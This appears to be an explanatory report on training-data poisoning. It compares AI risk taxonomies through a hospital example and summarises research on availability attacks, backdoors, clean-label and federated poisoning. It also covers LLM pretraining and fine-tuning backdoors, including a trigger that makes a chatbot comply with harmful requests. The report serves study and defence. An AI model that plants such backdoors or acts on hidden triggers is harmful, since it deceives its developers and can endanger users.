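Incident data can't establish how common poisoning is, because incident databases depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. In one edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the same taxonomies to reported events, only 2% of incidents occurred before deployment. That could mean that poisoning is rare or that people rarely detect it. Deepfake videos and scams are visible to their victims, but nobody reports a backdoor they haven't found, and a company that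 discovers bad records during testing has little reason to publicise them.

Slattery and colleagues also state that they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. The lack of interactions matters when an intruder copies the hospital's records and then alters them, because the repository does not link its entries for the two risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a separate survey in which experts judge which AI risks will cause the most severe harm. Their judgements may help a government or funder set priorities, but they don't describe a particular hospital's exposure.

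The codes themselves may also be unreliable. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant. Nobody has formally tested whether people outside the team would assign the same codes to new risks. The breach example suggests that they often wouldn't, at least when choosing between 2.1 and 2.2, and two subsidiaries that use the repository for their registers could easily code the same risk differently.

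Copies of the database add further uncertainty. PromptRiskDB lists 108 entries under 2.2, which fits the 7% in the published paper. However, it marks nine of the ten entries from IBM's catalogue as intentional, whereas a table in the paper's supplement shows no intentional risks from IBM. The difference may come from an error in either place or from a later correction. An organisation that relies on a particular code should take it from MIT's own spreadsheet and note the version. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) records four versions in 16 months, during which the database grew from about 770 risks to more than 1,700.

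### IBM, NIST and the joint guidance

IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) first sorts risks by where they originate, using four categories: input, inference (the stage at which a model processes a request), output, and non-technical risks. Within these, it groups risks by dimensions such as accuracy, fairness and robustness. Hallucination, in which a model produces false content, comes under output and robustness.

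This arrangement is convenient for training data because a poisoned record and a scrambled one both enter through the input, so a team can file either before it knows whether anyone acted deliberately. It is less helpful for theft, because copying a database changes neither the model's inputs nor its outputs. The Atlas does cover privacy and security in some form, and Slattery and colleagues found entries in it for 16 of their 24 subdomains, including all four in the table above. But the Atlas's four categories alone don't determine where to file a plain theft from storage.

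Bagehorn and colleagues also offer an open-source toolkit, Risk Atlas Nexus, for working across competing catalogues. It stores several of them in one database, including those of IBM, MIT, NIST and OWASP, and records which entries correspond. A company that has sorted its risks under one scheme can look up related entries in another. It can also add its own categories, or use a language model to suggest which risks are relevant to a planned application.

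These links help readers find related entries, but the linked terms aren't equivalent. The Atlas lists OWASP's "overreliance" as related to hallucination. Overreliance is a user's excessive trust in a model, and hallucination is the model's false output. The two often occur together but have different causes and remedies. A link between IBM's input risks and MIT's 2.2 would have the same weakness, since IBM's heading describes where a risk arises and MIT's describes a kind of attack.

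NIST's Generative AI Profile, which adapts the institute's AI risk management framework to generative systems, is harder to compare. It is almost certainly the 2024 NIST document in the repository, because the risks Slattery and colleagues took from that document include toxic content and environmental harm. They assigned its risks to ten subdomains, which include privacy and false information but not subdomains 2.2 or 7.3.

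NIST's profile may still cover attacks on generative AI. The coders gave each risk only one subdomain, so they could have put a broad cybersecurity entry, covering both AI-assisted hacking and attacks on AI systems, under 4.2 (cyberattacks and weapons), which is one of the ten. Someone who filters the repository for NIST's entries under "security vulnerabilities and attacks" will get no results and could wrongly conclude that the profile has nothing on the subject.

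The joint government guidance has three headings (data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift), and the second describes its contents poorly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists five risks under it: attacks on machine learning, missing or faulty metadata (the information that describes a dataset), statistical bias, deliberately planted falsehoods, and duplicate records. Metadata usually goes missing without malice, bias can come from a poor sample, and the Centre calls the duplicates unintended. The section also covers model inversion, which doesn't modify the data.

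The Centre probably grouped these risks because an organisation deals with many of them in the same way, by inspecting data before training on it. That is a good reason to group them, but the name can mislead. If staff file 500 accidental duplicates under "maliciously modified data", executives who see only the heading will think the organisation has been attacked.

The Centre's definition of data security includes protection against unauthorised access, but all three headings concern whether the data is right, so a breach has no obvious place among them.

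### Three events under each scheme

Suppose the hospital suffers three incidents while preparing data for its prescription model. A labelling contractor deliberately marks dangerous prescriptions of one drug as safe. An outsider copies patient records from cloud storage. A faulty import scrambles the dose column. The table classifies these incidents using each scheme's published definitions. It omits NIST's profile because MIT's coding of it is too coarse to place the incidents.

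| Event | MIT domain | MIT causal codes | IBM category | Joint guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor plants false labels | 2.2 | Human, intentional, pre-deployment | Input | Maliciously modified data, or data supply chain |
| Outsider copies a storage bucket | 2.1 or 2.2 | Human, intentional, pre-deployment | Unclear | No heading |
| Import scrambles a column | 7.3 (3.1 for a chatbot) | Human, unintentional, pre-deployment | Input | Data supply chain or maliciously modified data (drift if after launch) |

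The schemes agree most closely on the contractor's case. All of them have an obvious place for deliberate tampering with training data, and they differ mainly in what the heading names. MIT's domain is named for the attack and IBM's category for the point of entry. The joint guidance allows either, since the contractor's labels were malicious and came from an outside supplier. The hospital could use any of these headings, provided that the description names the contractor and the drug.

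They differ more on the bucket. MIT has two possible headings for it because it covers all kinds of harm from AI, including harm to the people in the data. IBM's categories follow a model's inputs, processing and outputs, and the joint guidance is organised around the condition of the data. Neither of these two schemes has a natural place for the theft, because it leaves the hospital's copy intact. A conventional cybersecurity register would probably already include this kind of theft, but the AI team may assume the security team has recorded the bucket when the security team doesn't know it exists.

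The schemes differ most on the scrambled column because they classify it by different points in the same chain of events. IBM's category depends on where the fault entered, whatever the hospital builds with the data, while MIT's domain depends on what the model later gets wrong. If the hospital uses the damaged column for both a prescription model and a chatbot, a single bad import counts as one risk in IBM's scheme and two in MIT's. Under the joint guidance, the category depends on timing. An error in third-party data before training is a supply-chain problem, the hospital's own processing errors fit best among the unintentional errors under "maliciously modified data", and a change in the incoming data after launch is drift.

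With MIT's two taxonomies, the hospital could record cause and effect separately, as AISI Japan's guide does for attacks. The import error would then be one entry, with both models' failures listed as consequences. The team that maintains the import software would own that entry, whichever model failed first.

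## How does poisoned data change what a model learns?

The contractor who mislabels one drug's prescriptions can affect the hospital's model without touching it, because the training program processes false labels the same way as true ones. The harm depends partly on how many labels are false and partly on how the model learns from them.

### Two optimisation problems, one inside the other

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A formula called the loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels in the training data, and the training program looks for the parameters that make the loss as small as possible. Poisoning adds a second problem around this one, because the attacker looks for data that will make the defender's own training produce the model the attacker wants. Researchers call this a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation problem:

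> Choose P to maximise A(ŵ), where ŵ is the value of w that minimises L(w; C ∪ P).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- C is the clean training data, P is the poisoned data, and C ∪ P is the two together.
- w stands for the model's parameters.
- L(w; C ∪ P) is the loss of a model with parameters w on all the training data, clean and poisoned.
- ŵ ("w-hat") stands for the parameters the defender ends up with after training.
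- A(ŵ) is the attacker's objective, a score for how well the trained model serves the attacker's purpose.

The attacker can't set ŵ directly and can only choose P, usually within a budget such as 1% of the training set.

The main types of data poisoning differ in the attacker's goal. In availability poisoning, the attacker tries to increase the model's error on ordinary inputs. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one input and one wrong answer. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the objective as minimizing the model's loss on that pair, so that the wrong answer becomes the model's most likely output. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tries to make the model give the wrong answer on every input that contains the trigger and behave normally on all other inputs.

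A model with one parameter, w, can show how poisoning works. Suppose the clean data consists of 100 readings that average 0, and training sets w to the value that minimizes the total squared distance to the readings, which is their mean. An attacker who wants w to be as high as possible adds five readings of 40. The 105 readings now add up to 200, so w rises from 0 to about 1.9.

If training minimises the total absolute distance instead, w is the median, the middle value when the readings are in order. The five planted readings move it from halfway between the 50th and 51st clean readings to the 53rd. If the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the median shifts by about 0.06. Planting the five points at 40 million instead of 40 would not move the median further, but planting them at 80 would double the shift in the mean. The same poisoned data can therefore do far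 more damage to one learning method than to another.

The amount of clean data matters too. With 10,000 clean readings, five points at 40 move the mean to only 0.02. The attacker would need 500 planted readings at 40 to bring the mean back to 1.9, or five readings of about 3,800, which anyone who plotted the data would notice.

Neural networks, the layered models behind most modern image and language systems, have enough parameters to respond to a rare pattern in one way and to everything else in another, unlike an average. The dilution in the example is therefore a better guide to attacks that must outweigh the clean data than to attacks that exploit a pattern the clean data lacks. Experiments on large language models test this difference directly.

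Attackers rarely solve the two-level problem exactly, because they would have to retrain the model to evaluate each candidate for P. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the problem as intractable for deep neural networks (those with many layers). It notes that classical methods had failed on these networks, which led an earlier team to conclude that they resist poisoning better than other algorithms. The paper then introduces an approximation that works on them. The failure of a published attack is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, because the attacker's approximation may have been poor.

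### Availability poisoning

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked a type of classifier that was popular before deep networks became dominant. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them. The examples nearest to the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, determine its position, so one badly placed example can move it a lot.

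The researchers measured the attacker's success with the hinge loss:

> A = the sum, over all validation examples k, of max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

Here xₖ is an example the attacker holds back for checking, yₖ is its true class (+1 or −1), and f(xₖ) is the score the poisoned model gives it. An example adds nothing to the sum if the model classifies it correctly by a large enough margin, and adds more the further it falls on the wrong side.

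One poisoning attack on support vector machines starts with a copy of a real example, gives it the wrong label, and changes it in small steps, each in the direction that raises the hinge loss fastest. The attacker can calculate this direction because the model's boundary shifts smoothly as a training point moves, at least over short distances.

They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using pairs such as 7 and 1. Each model trained on 100 images. In the reported example runs, one planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling an image without altering it did much less damage. The attack gradually straightened the planted 7, which was labelled "1", until it looked rather like a 1.

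It is easy to read too much into these numbers. One image among 100 is about 1% of the data, and most organisations train on more than 100 examples. Biggio and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the entire training set. They call this generally unrealistic, but suggest that an attacker could use similar data instead. When they repeated the experiment with more planted images, the error rose steadily with the share of poisoned data but varied widely between runs.

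Later research suggests that lowering a deep network's overall accuracy takes much more poisoned data. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 result in which changes to 3% of the training set cut test accuracy by 11%, even under strong defences. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) points out that existing availability attacks assume the attacker can alter every training example. The paper uses "availability attack" more narrowly than most, to mean small changes to existing examples, and treats adding new ones as a separate type. Even so, the assumption fits a publisher who releases a doctored dataset much better than an outsider who slips in a few records.

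### Backdoors

A backdoor attack can work even when clean examples outnumber poisoned ones, because the two need not conflict. Suppose every training picture of a stop sign with a yellow sticker has the label "speed limit", and no clean picture has a sticker. The model can learn to associate the sticker with that label, which reduces its loss on the poisoned pictures without making it get any clean picture wrong.

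Neural networks have plenty of capacity to memorise exceptions. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes experiments in which networks learned datasets almost perfectly even though the labels were completely random. The survey infers that poisoning with false labels depends on this ability to memorise.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how well this works. In its scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train a model, or downloads a ready-made one, and accepts it if it scores well on the customer's own test data. The company is the attacker and can change anything about the training, although the researchers mainly used poisoned data.

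"BadNets" first tested the attack on a network that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the corner of the image, and the network was trained to read any digit with the trigger as the next digit up. It misread more than 99% of triggered images this way, while its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the trigger. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set, a share that a company controlling the training could easily supply but an outsider would find hard to insert.

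Researchers trained a detector on 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs so that it would identify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if the stop sign had a sticker on it.

| Model | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Not applicable | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
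| Bomb sticker | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower sticker | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu and colleagues consider the average accuracies comparable, and a customer looking only at the averages would probably accept all three poisoned models. However, the bomb version misread clean speed-limit signs noticeably more often than the honest model (last column), so a customer who had an honest model for comparison might have become suspicious. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

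The backdoor partly survived transfer learning, in which a developer takes an existing network and retrains only some of its layers for a new task. The team retrained a backdoored detector of American traffic signs on clean images of Swedish ones. Its accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. The backdoor doesn't explain the whole drop, because the accuracy of a network with no backdoor also fell, from 72.7% to 70.2%, when a sticker covered part of the sign. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version of the backdoor. To make it, the researchers found the neurons that respond to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20, which an attacker who can only add training data couldn't do.

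*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a much weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the model or its training data and can only add a few images, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. The attacker wants a face-recognition system, trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, to mistake one person for another.

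When researchers added five slightly varied photographs of one person to the training data, labelled with another person's name, the system identified the first person as the second in all ten repetitions of the experiment. In another test, they added 57 photographs of various people, digitally edited to include the same purple sunglasses and labelled with a chosen name. The system then gave that name for about 90% of test images with those sunglasses. The poisoned models' accuracy on ordinary faces stayed close to the clean model's 97.83%.

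The 57 poisoned images were less than 0.01% of the 600,000 in the dataset, but that figure probably makes the attack look more efficient than it was. The dataset has fewer than 500 photographs per person on average, so the poisoned images would be more than a tenth of those under the target's name. During training, the system also drew the same number of images for each name, so the other 1,282 people's photographs didn't dilute the poison.

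The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger, so a single success rate for "backdoor attacks" means little. In one variant, the researchers blended the glasses faintly into the planted images so that reviewers wouldn't notice them. Large black-framed glasses then succeeded only 7.25% of the time with 57 planted images, while purple sunglasses succeeded more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues say that the black-framed attack almost failed, but a 7.25% success rate might be enough at a door where several people can try. Xu and colleagues exclude backdoors from their study of how hard individual inputs are to poison because the difficulty depends largely on the trigger.

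It is also uncertain how far such results carry over to larger systems. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, a large and relatively difficult image collection. It criticises the field for relying on toy datasets and on triggers that never change. Because these papers test their defences against attacks, much of the evidence on backdoors in image classifiers also comes from small problems.

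### Clean-label targeted poisoning

The stop-sign attack needs false labels, which a careful reviewer could catch, and someone to place a sticker when the model is in use. Shafahi and colleagues tried to design an attack that needs neither. Their attacker wants the model to misclassify one target image, and plants images in the training data whose labels look right to an expert.

The method exploits the difference between what a person sees and what a network computes. A network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer classifies the image from those features. Shafahi and colleagues start with an ordinary image from the class they want the target to end up in, say a dog, and look for a poison image p that minimises:

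> ‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here t is the target image (say, a particular fish), b is the ordinary dog image, f gives an image's features, and the double bars measure distance. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's, the second keeps the poison looking like the dog, and β sets the balance between them. A reviewer therefore labels the poison "dog", although its features are nearly the same as the fish's. When the last layer learns to classify the poison as a dog, the decision boundary moves, and the fish usually ends up on the dog side too.

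Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on transfer learning, with every layer frozen except the last. They attacked 1,099 images of dogs and fish, using one poison image for each. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. They caution that a 100% success rate isn't normally achievable. The last layer had more trainable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it was certain to fit every example, including the poison.

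A single poison image failed once the researchers let all the layers learn. The earlier layers adjusted until the poison's features again resembled a dog's, while the target's features stayed the same. To prevent this, the researchers used about 50 poison images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This succeeded about 60% of the time in an attack on images of birds and dogs. The network was small, started from pretrained weights, and classified only 74.5% of clean images correctly. According to *MetaPoison*, its attack was the first of this kind to succeed against deep networks that start from random weights.

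Success also depends on how much the attacker knows. Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who hasn't seen the training data but knows the model and its parameters. They defend this assumption by arguing that many developers build on the same public networks. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, noted that researchers had demonstrated clean-label attacks only with complete knowledge of the victim's model, and presented a method for models the attacker can't see. But Xu and colleagues, citing a 2021 benchmark, report that attack performance drops severely when the attacker has to work with a substitute model.

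One set of experiments gave the attacker full knowledge, and the results still varied widely. The attacks targeted 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They tried to make the model misclassify each picture as each of the nine other classes, with poison making up 1% of the training data. Each of the 900 attacks was run eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but about 59% of the attacks succeeded every time, while about 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of the trials.

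Testing clean models can partly predict which targets are most vulnerable to poisoning. Xu and colleagues trained clean models from 100 different starting points and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly. Attacks on the images classified correctly least often succeeded 93.83% of the time on average. For the images classified correctly most often, the average fell as low as 47.28% in some classes. Shafahi and colleagues had earlier found a smaller effect, with attacks succeeding on 70% of unusual aeroplanes and 53% of random ones. The average success rate is therefore a poor estimate for any particular target. A hospital worried about one drug would do better to check how reliably its clean model handles prescriptions for that drug.

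The survey literature doesn't settle how well poisoning attacks transfer between models. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe one method of choosing false labels as effective and transferable to models the attacker can't inspect. They also write that existing metrics often miss the subtle effects of poisoning, and they call for standard benchmarks.

### Model poisoning in federated learning

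Participants in federated learning, such as phones or hospitals, keep their data and send only updates to the model's parameters to a central server. A malicious participant can poison its own data. It can also edit the update it sends, which is called model poisoning.

The server combines the updates by averaging, so the example with the mean applies again. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the server's step roughly as:

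> new model = old model + (η/n) × (the sum of the participants' updates)

Here n is the number of participants and η is a setting that controls how far the model moves in each round. If n is 100 and η is 1, the server shrinks every update to a hundredth of its size. An attacker who enlarges a malicious update a hundredfold reverses this shrinking, and the new model is close to the attacker's own. The honest updates interfere little because they largely offset one another once the model has nearly finished learning.

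Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 100 participants and on a next-word predictor with about 83,000 participants, each a Reddit user. They tried to make the classifier label cars with an unusual feature, such as green paint, as birds, and to make the predictor finish certain sentences with a chosen word. An ordinary photograph of a green car is enough to trigger the wrong label, so nobody has to alter the input after training.

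One malicious participant, selected for one round, immediately raised the success rate on these inputs to almost 100% without hurting performance on the main task. Poisoned data alone failed in the same test. Over many rounds, an attacker with 1% of the participants in the image task did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. In the word task, 0.01% of the participants, or about eight people, were enough for an average success rate of 50%. A data poisoner would need far more participants, though the paper is inconsistent about how many, giving 400 in the introduction and 2.5% in the results, which would be about 2,080.

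The backdoors faded as honest participants kept training. The backdoor triggered by green cars faded faster than the one triggered by cars in front of a striped wall, probably because honest participants' pictures were more like the green cars. The test conditions favored the attacker because only the attacker's data contained the chosen features, and because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the backdoor worked well for even one round.

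*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) says that replacing the model can be highly effective but is less realistic in practice because it assumes a stronger attacker. The paper considers it more realistic for several participants to submit slightly poisoned updates over many rounds. It also says that a lone attacker's backdoor may disappear as training continues.

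In another paper titled *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a common benchmark for 15 attacks and 17 defences. They classify model replacement as a hybrid because the attacker both poisons the local data and manipulates the update. They say most pure model poisoning aims only to stop the shared model from learning properly. They report that a server can counter the crudest versions, such as random noise, with robust statistics like the median. More careful attackers avoid standing out by keeping each malicious update within the normal spread of honest ones.

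### Why accuracy tests catch some poisoning and miss the rest

Developers usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on test examples it wasn't trained on. A successful availability attack tends to be noticed because it lowers this accuracy, while a backdoor attacker tries to keep it the same.

For this reason, researchers report two figures for a backdoor. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) calls them clean test accuracy and poison test accuracy. Clean test accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model gets right. Poison test accuracy, also called the attack success rate, is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean test accuracy. Testing on more clean images doesn't help, because none of them contain the trigger.

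Targeted poisoning is hard to detect from test accuracy because it can change a model's prediction on as little as one image. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so one more error lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Ordinary retraining can easily cause a bigger change than that.

Attacks on a whole category are intermediate in how easily tests detect them. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which an attacker who controlled 10% of the training data made a model misclassify 99% of one class, and they expect an ordinary test to reveal such an attack. In the hospital's case, if the contractor's drug accounts for 1% of prescriptions, even complete failure on that drug lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. A separate score for each drug would show the problem.

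All of this assumes that the test data is clean. If the same contractor labelled the hospital's test set, a model that passes dangerous prescriptions as safe would be scored as correct. Availability poisoning can also go unnoticed in a new model, because staff have no earlier version to compare it with and may attribute 80% accuracy to the difficulty of the problem.

Even the attack success rate needs a baseline. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* measures how often a model trained on clean labels misclassifies triggered images as the attacker's class. The rate is 0.1% for trucks that the attacker wants classified as deer, but 6.1% for dogs and cats, which a clean model already confuses. A reported success rate of 6% could therefore reflect a weak backdoor for trucks and deer but only ordinary mistakes for dogs and cats.

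## How much poisoned data does it take to affect a large language model?

Biggio and colleagues damaged their digit classifier with one planted image, but that image was 1% of the training data. A large language model learns from hundreds of billions of tokens (words or parts of words), and 1% of that is far more text than most attackers could plant. The danger therefore depends on whether the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs grows with the training data. Early research on poisoned pretraining data assumed that it does. Later experiments suggest that a few hundred documents are enough for simple backdoors, regardless of how much clean text is in the training data.

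### A fixed share of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. Their attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data and could write anything in the poisoned documents, but couldn't choose when they would appear in training and knew nothing about the model's design.

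The researchers then turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning them on sample conversations and afterwards on pairs of better and worse answers, to teach them to prefer the better ones. Developers call these later stages post-training. They often check post-training data by hand, but there is too much pretraining data for that. Poisoned data from an outsider is therefore more likely to enter during pretraining, and its effect has to survive post-training to reach users.

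Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks at the 0.1% rate:

- **Denial of service:** a trigger makes the model produce gibberish. This survived post-training, and some models responded with gibberish to every triggered prompt.
- **Context extraction:** a trigger makes the model repeat its prompt, which may contain private instructions. This survived too. In models with more than a billion parameters, it leaked more than a hand-written extraction attack did on clean models.
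- **Belief manipulation:** the model favours a chosen product or states a chosen falsehood, with no trigger. The bias survived.
- **Jailbreak:** a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. This had no measurable effect on safety after post-training, although the trigger often made the model's answers incoherent.

They then repeated the gibberish attack with less poisoned data. A poisoning rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% was the lowest rate that clearly worked.

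Every model in these experiments was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always one million tokens. The results therefore don't establish whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of tokens.

### The same 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of clean data to separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from the effect of their share of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio an influential 2022 study had found to be the most efficient use of computing power. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

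The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. That made 24 combinations, and they trained three models for each, 72 in total.

Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create the same gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had tested. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, so gibberish scores high. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had visibly deteriorated by then.

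Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed at every model size. With 250, every model ended training with an increase of more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues assumed. The middle two shares and the last column are calculated from the average length.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
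|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

If the attack depended on the share of poisoned data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training, after the models had seen about the same number of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500 of them.

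The two studies' results are more consistent than their headline figures. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues found that it worked with 420,000 but not with 168,000. The comparison is loose because the documents had different formats and only Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after post-training. Still, both results are consistent with a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens for this attack.

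The figure of 250 is imprecise because the researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250. The true threshold could be 120 or 240, and it could vary with model size within that range without the tests detecting it.

### Changing the mixture

Souly and colleagues also checked whether their finding depended on the gibberish attack or on how the poisoned data was spread through the training data. Full training runs are expensive, so they resumed training from saved copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German, which is a more controlled change than a collapse into gibberish but still easy to learn.

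Models learn from data in batches. Souly and colleagues varied the proportion of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far, though each example had somewhat less effect when more were packed into a batch. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and that the same number of examples produces fewer updates when concentrated in fewer batches. They expect this to matter little in practice, since a real attacker's documents would be thinly spread through the training data.

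The researchers also started from three points in Pythia's training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. The backdoor took hold after about four fully poisoned batches, regardless of how much clean text the model had already seen. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, many more than 250. Some of the difference is probably because packing many poisoned examples into each batch is inefficient. "Near-constant" means that the number needed hardly changes with the amount of clean data, not that 250 is enough for every attack.

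The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where an attacker might be a contractor who writes sample answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those that didn't.

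In a repeat of the test on GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the German backdoor passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, mattered more than the size of the dataset. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

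Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results:

> attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, 0.9^β shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. A larger n lowers the success rate, but very slowly. Under this formula, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the β needed for 80% success by only about a sixth.

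The formula describes the shape of the relationship better than it predicts exact numbers. It gives 32 examples for the smallest dataset, but the experiments needed at least 50. Rounding may explain the gap, because a base of 0.94 instead of 0.9 would give 54. Souly and colleagues also warn that quite different equations can fit the same results.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning backdoors, describes a general pattern in which a small number of poisoned examples is enough for several kinds of attack. Its evidence for pretraining comes from Souly and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm their finding.

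### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

In the earlier averaging example, extra clean readings diluted the five planted readings of 40. Souly and colleagues don't establish why a backdoor behaves differently. One possible explanation is that clean text doesn't conflict with the poison, as in the stop-sign attack.

A model with two parameters makes this concrete:

> prediction = w + v × s

Here s is 1 if a reading carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. All the clean readings have s = 0, so v has no effect on how well the model fits them. Training sets w to 0 to fit the clean readings and v to 40 to fit the five planted ones, and it would set the same values with ten million clean readings.

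The toy model can also explain why the count matters. Training changes parameters a little at a time, so suppose, for illustration, that each triggered example closes 1% of the remaining gap between v and 40. After 100 examples v has covered about 63% of the distance, and after 250 about 92%, however many clean examples come in between. A lower learning rate makes each step smaller, so the attacker needs more examples, as with GPT-3.5. But the toy model predicts that cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth would require 16 times as many examples, while the real increase was 4.5 times.

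In real networks, the weights that respond to the trigger also help with many other tasks, so training on clean text can gradually disturb a backdoor.

Another possible explanation is that extra clean data does dilute the poison, but larger models make up for it because they tend to learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues' results are evidence against this being the full explanation. The 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models were about equally vulnerable whether trained on half or double the usual amount of data, and Llama stayed the same size while its clean data grew a hundredfold. Still, both effects may occur at larger scales.

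The fine-tuning test also included one untriggered harmful request that the model learned to refuse for every triggered one that it learned to answer. The researchers increased only the harmless data, so the experiment shows that irrelevant data doesn't dilute a backdoor. It doesn't test what would happen if the refusals, which are the clean data most likely to interfere with the backdoor, greatly outnumbered the poison.

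If this interpretation is right, poisoned data without a trigger should be easier to dilute. A false statement about a drug competes with every true statement about the same drug, so an attacker may need more false statements when the training data covers the drug well. The experiments on the number of poisoned examples didn't test this case.

### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues published the best-known study of untriggered poisoning in medicine in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, the researchers added AI-generated medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular dataset for training language models. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with this misinformation significantly increased the risk of medically harmful output.

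That share is about six times what 250 documents take up in Souly and colleagues' largest dataset, but the figures aren't really comparable, because the 250 documents made a hidden phrase reliably produce gibberish, while the larger share made harmful medical statements more common. A hospital also can't tell from a percentage whether a model trained on ten times as much text would need ten times as much misinformation for the same effect. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by a US health agency, concludes only that a small amount of misinformation can produce models that endanger patients.

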